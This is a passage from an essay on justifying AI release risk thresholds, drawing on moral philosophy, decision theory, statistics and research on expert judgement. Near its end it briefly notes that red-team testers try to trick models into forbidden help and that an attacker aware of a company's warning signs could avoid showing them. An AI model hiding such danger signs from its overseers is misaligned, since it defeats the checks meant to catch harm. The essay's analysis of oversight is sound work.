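Dancy answers that a principle of this kind would be a "cosmic accident", meaning that nothing deep would explain why it held. A company doesn't need that explanation if the formula works. It has more reason to worry about the number of exceptions. The exception for dangerous details needs its own exception for details that are already in standard textbooks, and that may need another. People can use a rule with three exceptions, but not one with 3,000. Dancy's examples show that such complications exist, but they don't show that the list of exceptions is endless.

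### What principles add

McKeever and Ridge also argue for principles from the fact that a wise person can make good decisions in many situations she has never met. They argue that she can do this only if there is a pattern, with a limited number of facts that can be reasons and a limited number of conditions that can cancel or strengthen them. She therefore relies on principles even if she never thinks about them, just as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule.

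Some critics reply that people know many things without principles. Others say that wisdom may fail in entirely new circumstances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The second reply is a problem for basing AI thresholds on judgement, because advanced AI may be such a circumstance. The comparison with grammar gives little support to derivation either, since nobody can use a principle as a premise until someone has stated it.

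The practical arguments for principles are stronger. One is that principles guard against special pleading, in which people interpret their duties to suit themselves while sincerely believing they are impartial. A person can adopt a principle before her interests are at stake, and if she announces it, breaking it later will be embarrassing. Koessler and colleagues gave much the same reason for setting risk thresholds before a model is finished.

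Dancy agrees that special pleading is a problem, but his remedy is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. He admits that this isn't infallible and points out that principles aren't either. Still, whatever distorted the first look will probably distort the second, unless somebody else looks. A principle can help, but only if it is definite. An executive who wants to release a model can easily persuade herself that its help for novices is not "meaningful". If the principle instead set a limit of 15% of novices and the result was 20%, she would find it much harder to argue that the model was within the limit.

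Principles can also make people inflexible. Dancy describes people who won't make the decision that the facts obviously call for because they can't reconcile it with an earlier one. A company that withheld a model last year on weak evidence might withhold a harmless one this year just to be consistent. It would do better to change the principle openly and explain why. It would lose some credibility, but critics could examine its reasoning.

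Another argument for principles is that they make people predictable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* describes two people. Gerry is predictable because he accepts moral principles, and Patty is predictable because she reliably judges the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks we can rely on people like Patty, just as we rely on most people to act sensibly. That is true of friends and colleagues who broadly agree about what matters. Rival AI companies often don't agree, and each may hurry if it can't tell what the others will do. They could more easily predict a company that, like Gerry, accepted principles, and could tell when it had broken its word.

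### Small worlds

The most developed principles for choosing under uncertainty come from formal decision theory. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) introduces its version with a cook making an omelette. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. These three acts and the two possible states of the egg give six possible outcomes. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy seven axioms acts as if they had assigned a probability to each state of the world and a value to each outcome, then chosen the act with the highest expected value.

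To use the theory, a person has to list the possibilities in advance. In the extreme case, he would choose a single plan for the rest of his life that covered every contingency. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They have to limit themselves to a small world, like the cook's, and ignore the rest. Savage could not state general rules for choosing a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

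Savage also found that a small world can mislead someone whose choices in it are perfectly consistent. In one of his examples, Jones is thinking of buying a convertible, which he would enjoy more if he managed to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose Jones puts the chance of the holiday at 50%, and the car is worth three units to him with the holiday and one without. A ticket that wins the car if the holiday happens is then worth 1.5 units, and one that wins it if the holiday doesn't happen is worth 0.5. An observer who assumed the car was always worth the same would conclude from his choices that Jones thought the holiday 75% likely. Savage believed people would seldom be misled this way, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and advised caution.

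A risk model for AI can go wrong in a related way. Suppose society's defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding and would do 100 units of harm if it did. If they are strong, the chance is 0.2% and the harm 10 units. The expected harm is 1.01 units. An analyst who left defences out of the small world and multiplied the average chance (1.1%) by the average harm (55 units) would get only about 0.6.

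In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore compares Savage's axioms to Euclid's geometry. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to 180 degrees, but those of a triangle thousands of miles across add up to more, because the Earth is round. Binmore thinks modern economists similarly apply Savage's theory too widely when they treat it as the rational way to make every decision. He also stresses that the theory requires people to be consistent but not accurate. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain.

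Binmore says Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. Savage actually used the phrase about planning a whole life at once. He thought people had a great deal of practice at isolating small worlds and largely agreed on how to do it.

Parts of an AI company's decision do fit into a small world. For example, an analyst can list the main ways in which screening by suppliers might affect one known route to a biological weapon. But routes to harm that nobody has foreseen lie outside the small world, so a threshold derived from a risk model depends on the judgement that they don't matter much. Bridge engineers make a similar judgement, but they have long experience of which loads they can safely ignore.

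### Revising principles and judgements together

The French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage a problem that tested Savage's axioms against his own preferences. It has four gambles, which Savage set out as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
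| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they give no reason to choose within either pair. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. Once Savage saw this, he switched to preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 and concluded that he had corrected an error.

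Savage wrote that anyone who still held both original preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the axiom. He thought people must choose between the preferences and the axiom by reflection, because deduction is usually of little use here.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls turned this kind of mutual adjustment into a general method. People start from their considered judgements, those they hold with confidence and did not form in fear or for their own gain. They then look for principles that fit these judgements. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure and continue until everything fits. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

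A company could apply the method to its thresholds. Suppose its principle is that each release may carry a 1% risk of disaster, and it calculates that 20 releases would carry a combined risk of 18%. If everyone finds 18% intolerable, the company should change the principle, perhaps by capping the total risk. In other cases, a principle should correct a judgement. Staff might accept a risk from a familiar chatbot but refuse the same risk from a new AI laboratory assistant with the same benefits. Unless they can name a relevant difference, they should treat the two risks alike.

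Agreement between principles and judgements is worth having, but a group can reach it and still be wrong, and two groups that start from different judgements may settle on different thresholds. The executives who set thresholds often stand to gain from a release, so Rawls would have them set aside some of their initial judgements.

### One chain of reasoning or several lines

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related contrast in his 2014 essay "Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking". In sequence thinking, a person follows one explicit chain of reasoning and accepts its conclusion. In cluster thinking, a person considers the question from several angles and limits the influence of any that rely on uncertain reasoning. Karnofsky valued sequence thinking for exploring ideas but trusted cluster thinking more for final decisions.

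Probability theory can explain part of their appeal. A chain of reasoning becomes less certain with every doubtful premise it needs, but a conclusion becomes more certain with each independent piece of evidence for it. Suppose three such pieces would each, on their own, raise an undecided person's confidence from 50% to 75%. Each multiplies the odds by three, so together they raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. The effect disappears if all three come from the same expert.

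Cluster thinking also offers some protection against enormous numbers that can dominate an expected-value calculation, since a claim about trillions of future lives becomes one consideration among several. But nobody has a rule for how much each consideration should count, and a person can hide a bias in the weights more easily than in a chain of written premises. Cluster thinking may also lead people to dismiss a sound argument because it is unfamiliar. In 1942 no explosion had ever set the air on fire, and only Teller's reasoning suggested that an atomic bomb might, but the physicists were right to check it.

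### A standard without a procedure

Someone can defend a formal theory while conceding that people can't calculate their way through most decisions. A principle may be a standard, which explains what makes a decision right, without being a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" is a standard for success, but investors can't follow it directly because they don't know tomorrow's prices. "Have a diversified portfolio" is a more useful guide.

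Utilitarians, who think that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, have long relied on this distinction. R. M. Hare, for instance, thought that people should normally follow fairly simple moral rules and use the utilitarian standard to think critically about those rules. Similarly, a company could treat the calculation of costs and benefits as its standard and a capability threshold as its procedure. Its staff still couldn't do the calculation on the day of a release, but that would no longer be an objection to using it as the standard.

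Some standards are too vague to apply even when all the facts are known. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example that teachers must set work appropriate to their students' abilities. Anthropic's aim of keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low" is similarly vague. A more specific principle, such as a requirement to treat equal risks equally whichever model they come from, can narrow such a standard without fully determining what it requires.

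The comparison with investors is also limited because an investor finds out later whether she bought at a low price, while a company whose threshold is too lax may see no sign of it for years and then face a catastrophe. The company therefore needs a way to use the standard beforehand. Savage wanted his axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", and a company can check a threshold chosen by judgement in the same way. For example, if its executives believe that disaster would be a million times as bad as success would be good, a limit of 0.1% is far too high under the break-even formula. They should then lower the limit or say which part of the formula they reject.

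## Can a threshold be justified if nothing singles out its exact position?

A consistency check can show that a limit is far too high, but it rarely gives a reason to prefer one of two close figures. If a company's reasons for a 1% limit support 0.9% just as well, a critic may conclude that the limit is arbitrary and has no authority.

The objection treats three questions as one: whether to have a line, what range it must fall in, and which point in that range to choose. Voting ages show that these questions can be answered separately. A country needs a minimum age because officials have to either give each person a ballot or refuse. Almost everyone can see why five is too young and forty too old. But no fact about human development favours 18 over 17 or 19, and few people think this makes elections illegitimate.

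An AI company also has to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model, so it needs a threshold. It may not need one for precautions it can adjust gradually, such as how many conversations it reviews. Reasons can also narrow the range. In the earlier example, people who put the loss at 99 or 999 times the benefit could agree on a range from 0.1% to 1%, though not on a point within it.

A small error in the position of the line also costs much less than a large one. Suppose the loss L is 99 times the benefit B, so that the break-even risk is 1%, but the company uses 0.9% by mistake. It will wrongly withhold a model with a 0.95% risk, and so give up an expected gain of

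B − 0.0095 × 100B = 0.05B

If it had used 5% instead, it could have released a model with a 4% risk, for an expected loss of 3B. That loss is sixty times as large. Near the break-even point, the reasons on each side almost balance, so it is hard to choose an exact threshold, but a slightly wrong choice does little harm overall.

### The puzzle of the heap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces the worry about neighbouring figures to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The paradox's name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". Ten thousand grains of wheat make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap surely leaves a heap. But anyone who accepts both claims can apply the second 10,000 times and conclude that zero grains make a heap.

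In an older version of the encyclopedia's entry, the argument also runs in the other direction. One grain isn't a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of wheat is a heap. At least one step must be wrong, but rejecting a step seems to mean that a single grain can make the difference, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) says seems ridiculous too. He points out that the puzzle would disappear if "heap" had a precise definition, but the word is vague.

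Philosophers still disagree about the solution. Some think there is an exact boundary that nobody can know, and others think that "this is a heap" can be partly true. On many of these views, the rule about uncertainty derived near the start explains how the argument can mislead people. If someone is 99.99% confident in each of the 10,000 steps, the uncertainties add up to one, and the argument doesn't guarantee any confidence in its conclusion. They can therefore find every step very plausible and still reject the conclusion.

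A critic of thresholds makes the same mistake if he argues that 1% is no better than 0.9%, 1.1% is no better than 1%, and so on, until he concludes that a limit of 50% is as good as any other. Clear cases still differ even if there is no sharp natural boundary between them. The puzzle is also no reason to avoid drawing a line. A grain merchant who charges by the heap has to say how many bushels make a heap, and an AI company that restricts help for "novices" has to say who counts as one.

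A single grain probably never determines whether something is a heap, but every added bit of risk makes harm a little more likely. So even if nothing singles out 1% as the threshold, the difference between 0.9% and 1% may matter a lot to the people exposed.

### Conclusions and determinations

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed how a rule can have good grounds without following logically from them. In *Question 95. Human law* (available in English from New Advent), he explains how human laws derive from natural law, the basic principles of right conduct that people can grasp by reason.

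Aquinas says that some laws follow from a principle as conclusions from premises, as "one must not kill" follows from "one should do harm to no man". Other laws, which he calls determinations, settle what a principle leaves open. Natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, for example, but doesn't fix the punishment. He compares the lawmaker to a craftsman who has the general idea of a house and must give it some particular shape. A builder who makes the front door three feet high has misunderstood what a house is for, but the purpose of a house gives no reason to prefer a door of 6 feet 8 inches to one of 6 feet 10.

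Punishment is the better comparison for a risk threshold because the exact choice matters to the people it affects. Forty years in prison would be unjust for an ordinary burglary, and an afternoon would be too little. Perhaps four years and five years are both defensible. But the burglar still cares very much which he gets, and if he gets five, he can fairly complain when another burglar gets four for the same crime. Once a country has settled on a sentence, fairness gives it a new reason to apply that sentence to everyone who commits that crime.

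Aquinas held that a conclusion gets some of its force from natural law, whereas a determination has only the force of human law. The duty not to kill would exist without legislation, but the duty not to drive faster than 70 miles an hour on an empty motorway exists mainly because a legislature with authority over the road chose that number. This reasoning defends a legislature's choice of an arbitrary line better than an AI company's. A company can bind its own staff with a threshold and make promises to the public, but it has no authority to settle how much risk strangers should bear. It therefore can't defend its exact figure just by saying that somebody had to choose one.

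Aquinas also gave reasons for having a line that apply wherever it falls. Following Aristotle, he preferred fixed laws, where possible, to leaving every case to wise judges. It is easier to find a few wise lawmakers than many wise judges, and lawmakers have time to consider many cases, while a judge must rule on each as it arises. Lawmakers also decide before love, hatred or greed can affect their view of a particular case.

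The legal philosopher John Finnis gives a modern version of this account in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (1990). He thinks people need law partly because they can seldom agree unanimously on how to act together. Lawyers therefore define terms and rules with artificial clarity, to create "bright lines" that give a citizen or a judge a yes-or-no answer in as many cases as possible. For example, a driver can find out whether she is speeding without having to decide what speed would be ideal.

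Finnis also denies that most practical questions have a single best answer. He argues that they usually have several incompatible right answers, as well as many wrong ones, and that reason doesn't require people to choose one right answer over the others. This is because human goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure by which someone could rank every option. He isn't a sceptic about right and wrong, and he says the fact that people disagree is logically irrelevant. He was arguing against Ronald Dworkin, who held that most hard legal cases have one right answer.

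Anyone who accepts the break-even formula will reject that reason, because the formula puts every gain and loss on one scale and gives a single answer. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because someone who believes an exact best limit exists, but can only place it between 0.1% and 1%, also has to pick a point without a reason that singles it out. The two sides would still disagree about whether a better estimate could ever remove the need for that choice.

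Regulators can choose a threshold's exact position only within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories* describes determination as a rational but "more or less non-deductive" selection among alternatives. *Finnis on “Determinatio” and Traditions of Practice*, a legal commentary, notes that Finnis still thinks the lawmaker is highly constrained, largely by tradition. A new biological threshold for AI would similarly have to fit existing laboratory rules and the thresholds that regulators had already set for comparable dangers, which might reduce a wide range to a few plausible figures.

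### Five percent

Scientists have argued for decades about the threshold for statistical significance, whose exact position nobody can derive. Suppose a researcher tests a fertiliser and gets a better harvest. She can calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large if the fertiliser did nothing. By convention, she may call the result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, or one in 20.

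The convention owes much to the British statistician Ronald Fisher (1925). When measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, one in 20 falls more than 1.96 standard deviations (a measure of spread) from the average. Fisher wrote that 1.96 was "nearly 2" and that it was "convenient" to put the limit there. He added that a researcher who used two standard deviations would follow up a false lead only once in 22 trials.

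Convenience explains the exact position of Fisher's threshold, and the limited harm from false leads helps to explain its general range. According to *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023), Fisher knew that other people would quickly try to repeat a promising farming result and would drop it if their attempts kept failing. A lenient threshold made sense because a false alarm did less harm than missing something useful. Fisher used the threshold to decide which results to ignore. To establish a fact, he wanted a well-designed experiment that rarely failed to meet it.

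There was no mathematical reason to prefer Fisher's threshold to those other statisticians had chosen. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a limit of 0.005 in 1885, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* recommended three standard errors, which chance alone exceeds about once in 370 trials.

Fisher used the 0.05 threshold to screen out weak results. Later researchers often forgot that purpose, and many came to treat any result that passed as a discovery. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* of mechanical decisions around a "sacred" criterion. Officials similarly kept the one-in-a-million standard for chemicals and often forgot what it was for.

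### A stricter line, or no common line

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed moving the threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They accepted that any particular threshold is arbitrary, but argued that 0.05 was too lax. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, which is about the ratio they suggest for psychology experiments. At the 0.05 level, about 50 of the 1,000 false hypotheses will pass by chance. Even if all 100 true ones pass too, a third of the "discoveries" will be false. At 0.005, only about five false hypotheses will pass, or roughly 5% of the discoveries.

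They also calculated how strongly a result favours a real effect over no effect. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a real effect by at most about 3.4. If the odds were ten to one against the effect before the experiment, they are still about three to one against it afterwards. A p-value of 0.005 multiplies the odds by 14 to 26, which makes the same effect more likely than not.

Under the stricter limit, studies need samples about 70% larger to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. Benjamin and colleagues thought this worthwhile because scientists would waste less effort building on false results. They would call results with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive", so that a researcher who narrowly missed the limit wouldn't have to treat her finding as worthless. Their reasons show that 0.05 is a poor choice for surprising claims, but the same reasons would support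 0.004 or 0.006 about as well as 0.005.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that the new limit was "equally arbitrary". (Alpha is the chosen significance level.) The calculation depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and they doubted that anyone knew that share. They also worried that larger studies would leave less money for repeating other people's experiments, and would discourage research on people who are hard to recruit, such as patients with rare genetic variants.

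"Justify Your Alpha" argues that researchers should choose their own significance level for each study and justify it before collecting data, ideally by comparing the consequences of each kind of mistake. It quotes a later remark of Fisher's that no scientist uses one fixed level in all circumstances, and that a scientist instead "gives his mind to each particular case".

Genetics combines a convention with a derivation. Its limit for claims about the whole genome is 5 in 100 million. Lakens and colleagues point out that this still controls the overall rate of false positives at 5%, because geneticists test so many places at once. With a million independent tests, the calculation is

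0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005

The division follows from a rule, but the 5% at the start is still a choice.

I think Lakens and colleagues are right, for the reason Rudner gave about drugs and belt buckles. In the laboratory trial described earlier, chance alone would give the people using the model a lead of ten percentage points or more about one time in six. A company using the 5% level would dismiss the result, while one using a 25% level would treat it as a warning. If a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, the second company has chosen better, even though it can't justify choosing 25% over 24%.

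But if everyone chooses separately, outsiders lose a common standard. Benjamin and colleagues thought a consistent benchmark helped people who read research, and it would also help people compare AI companies. Regulators could keep much of this benefit by setting one level for each danger that applies to all companies, perhaps with different levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Lines that stand out

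A common line is useful only if people can settle on the same one. In the 1950s, the American economist Thomas Schelling studied how people do this. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither and couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Neither was inherently the best choice, but each stood out, and each person could expect the other to notice it. Such choices are called focal points, or Schelling points.

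Round numbers often serve as focal points. This is a possible reason, though not one Anthropic has stated, for setting its AI research threshold at a doubling of the pace rather than at 2.3 times. Rivals could more easily converge on a doubling, and the public could more easily remember it. But a range can contain several focal points. The EU chose 10<sup>25</sup> operations and California chose 10<sup>26</sup>, and neither stands out more than the other, so somebody still has to get the parties to agree on one.

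In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that a line like this can also stop gradual erosion. He imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might sensibly accept, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. But each pill would leave him slightly less opposed to murder when he considered the next one, so he may keep accepting until he becomes a murderer, which he would never have agreed to at the start.

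Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a definite limit, say five pills, and make it binding. Gandhi could give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Nothing makes the sixth pill especially harmful, but the limit works because the alternative is however many pills Gandhi would end up taking without it.

The same can happen to a company with a limit of 1%. Suppose it releases a model at 1.02% because the excess is tiny, and then treats 1.02% as the new limit. If each exception raises the limit by 2% of its current value, 35 exceptions will double it. As in the heap argument, people accept each small step because no single step seems to matter. They can stop this by agreeing on a firm line and refusing to cross it. The line's position need not have been special beforehand, because their agreement to stop there gives them a reason to defend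 it.

However, a threshold erodes only if one step makes people more willing to take the next, or less able to refuse it. Alexander conceded that several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general. The exception itself became a clear line. The emergency exception for vaccine design could work the same way if it applied only to officially declared epidemics. It would then have a clear limit, unlike a decision to overlook a small excess "just this once".

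A threshold that is hard to weaken is also hard to change for good reasons. If new evidence shows that the limit should be 0.5%, a company that has taught everyone to defend 1% may struggle to change it. One remedy is to review the limit on a fixed date, away from any release, which would also reduce the commercial pressure to loosen it.

### What a free choice can hide

Defenders of a threshold sometimes treat any point within a reasonable range as harmless, which is fair when the range is narrow and the people who gain are also the people at risk. It is much less fair when the range is a 0.1% to 1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, the difference between those limits is 72 million expected deaths.

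Even a choice between two nearby thresholds can move risk from one group to another. In the calculation at the start of this section, releasing the model with a 0.95% risk brought a net gain of only 0.05B, which is an expected benefit of about 0.99B minus an expected loss of about 0.94B. If the company and its customers get most of the benefit while the whole world shares the loss, the choice between 0.9% and 1% matters a great deal to someone who never uses the model, even though it barely changes the total net gain.

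When every point in a range is defensible, outsiders can rarely show that a company's choice of one point was biased, but a pattern across several choices is easier to detect. Suppose a company sets separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with a defensible range from 0.1% to 1%, and it chooses 1% every time. Its total permitted risk is then about 3% rather than 0.3%. This would look suspicious even though each choice is reasonable by itself, just as it would if a referee gave every close decision to the home team. The company could address the suspicion by letting people who don't profit from the release choose the point, or by agreeing in advance to take the cautious end of the range whenever its reasons don't single out a point.

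Readers can also mistake an exact threshold for a scientific finding. Someone who reads that a model is "below the 1% risk threshold" may think scientists have found that danger begins at 1%, and that a model at 0.99% is safe. Researchers made a similar mistake when they treated a p-value of 0.049 as a discovery and one of 0.051 as nothing. An intermediate category like "suggestive" helps, because a model that narrowly passes can still get some extra precautions. It also requires a second threshold, though less depends on the exact position of each.

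The company can prevent much of the misunderstanding by publishing the range along with the exact limit. It could write that its reasons support a limit between 0.1% and 1%, that it chose 0.2%, near the bottom of that range, because most of the people at risk will not use the model, and that it could not have justified 0.2% over 0.25%. Critics could then challenge the range, the reason for choosing a low limit, or the company's right to choose, without wasting time on the difference between 0.2% and 0.25%.

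## Is expert judgement more reliable than a formal rule?

Even a company that publishes its range asks outsiders to trust the judgement of the people who chose it and decide which models fall within it. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested expert judgement by having experts and simple formulas predict the same events and comparing their accuracy. The formulas have usually done at least as well. But nearly all the events were common ones, like failing a course or breaking parole, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

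### Clinicians against formulas

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 men released on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were about as good as the count at predicting which men would keep their parole. When they predicted that a man would break it, one psychiatrist was right 51% of the time, the same as the count, and another only 30%.

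In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in his or her head, with statistical prediction, in which an explicit rule combines it. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did as well or better in every study, after a correction to one that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians. In one of the early studies, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading about their hobbies, families and test results. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

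*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), formulas did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians did better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and their training and experience made little difference. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they gave no basis for predicting where clinicians would do better.

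Formulas and experts performed about equally well in nearly half the studies, so the evidence shows that formulas are seldom worse, but not that they are always better. When the two perform equally well, the formula is still preferable if it costs less, and outsiders can check it more easily.

### Equal weights

Robyn Dawes, an American psychologist, showed that even a crude formula can predict better than experts. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he describes how the University of Oregon chose graduate students in psychology. He measured the accuracy of predictions by their correlation with results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave the students, though he could use only 23 students for this comparison. A formula with weights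 fitted to earlier results reached 0.38. A formula that gave equal weight to a student's test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached 0.48.

To use equal weights, someone first has to put the facts on a common scale, by measuring how far each is above or below average in standard deviations. Dawes mentions two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and grades of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Suppose the average applicant has a score of 650 and grades of 3.5, with standard deviations of 75 and 0.25. The totals are then

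First applicant: (750 − 650)/75 + (3.3 − 3.5)/0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53

Second applicant: (680 − 650)/75 + (3.7 − 3.5)/0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

The second applicant ranks higher. Counting the test score twice would reverse the order, so the weights matter in close cases. Over many applicants, though, different weights give similar rankings. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first twice and one that counts the second twice still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights generally do better than equal ones only when there are at least 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula.

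Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. Experts are also inconsistent, while a formula treats every case the same way. When the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas to imitate how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients, 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

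An AI company could use this finding even without any record of disasters. Its experts could choose five tests that bear on biological weapons, agree that a higher score on each means more danger, and add up the standardised results. This would probably rank models more consistently than the experts would in a meeting, but it wouldn't determine where to put the threshold. Dawes defended correlation as a measure of success on the grounds that most social choices involve picking the best options from a group, such as the best 20 applicants. A company has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and even the most dangerous of ten models could be harmless.

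### What "better on average" leaves out

Recht argues that Meehl's contest favoured formulas almost by definition. The questions had a small set of possible answers, the evidence could be made machine-readable, and the judges scored predictions by their average success. If the future resembles the past, the best average comes from consistently using the rule that would have worked best on past cases.

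Meehl himself described a case that a formal rule would miss. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has a broken leg this Friday will predict that he stays at home. Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but he wanted to count how often the exceptions they made to the rule turned out to be right. In many studies, the exceptions were wrong often enough to cancel the benefit of the correct ones.

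The choice of score matters a great deal when disasters are rare. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous. A rule that passes every model is right 99% of the time but useless. A cautious assessor who stops the dangerous model and ten harmless ones is right only 90% of the time. If missing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's one mistake is 100 times as bad as the assessor's ten combined. A company can weight errors this way when scoring a formula, as Recht's mathematics allows, but it would still need enough dangerous models to learn from.

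Odds matter even when a case is unique, which answers a common objection to formulas. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, who would be foolish to ignore whether the six-chamber revolver holds one bullet or five. The odds also matter for a single release of a single model.

But the prisoner knows how many bullets there are, whereas in other cases the odds can depend on which group a case is placed in. Grove and Meehl acknowledge this difficulty. A patient's chance of recovery will look different among people of the same age than among people with the same diagnosis. An AI model might belong with earlier chatbots, new technologies in general or powerful weapons. Those groups have very different rates of disaster, and someone has to judge which is most relevant.

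### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert judgement. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he understood each one, but his predictions proved nearly worthless. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who often thought of a single good plan without comparing options. The two men nevertheless concluded that people can acquire reliable intuition under two conditions.

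Expert judgement is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain clues to what will happen, and people can learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick individual shares don't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasters don't meet it either. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts made such forecasts no better than ordinary newspaper readers did.

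An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Someone can feel very confident because all the evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy or repeats itself. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients.

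Feedback is the condition most clearly missing for AI catastrophes. Nobody has been able to compare dozens of models that caused epidemics with dozens of similar models that didn't. An executive who has approved 20 releases without a disaster may feel experienced, but if each had carried a 1% risk, the chance of 20 clean releases would still have been 82% (0.99<sup>20</sup>). It would take about 300 clean releases of equal risk to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1%. If a company adds safeguards and no disaster follows, it also can't tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed.

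It is harder to say whether the environment is regular. There may be reliable early signs that a model is about to become dangerous, but nobody can confirm that they are reliable without seeing what follows. An attacker who knows which signs a company looks for can also avoid showing them.

Some parts of the problem meet both conditions. A tester who tries to trick a model into giving forbidden help finds out within minutes whether the trick worked, and can try thousands of times. A biologist who has trained students for 20 years has seen which laboratory steps they get wrong. Kahneman and Klein point out that most professionals are skilled in some of their tasks but not others, and find it hard to tell where their skill ends. The biologist's view of what a beginner can do in a laboratory therefore deserves more trust than her view of how many terrorist groups will try, even if she feels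 equally sure of both.

### What a formula needs

The same shortage of outcomes makes it hard to build a reliable formula. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements: the right variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that won't soon make the formula obsolete. A formula for AI catastrophe could easily be worth its cost, but it would fail the requirements for a measurable outcome and similar cases. It would probably also become outdated quickly, since a test that was hard for last year's models may be trivial for this year's. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights to five variables would take 75 to 100 past cases, and they would have to include some catastrophes.

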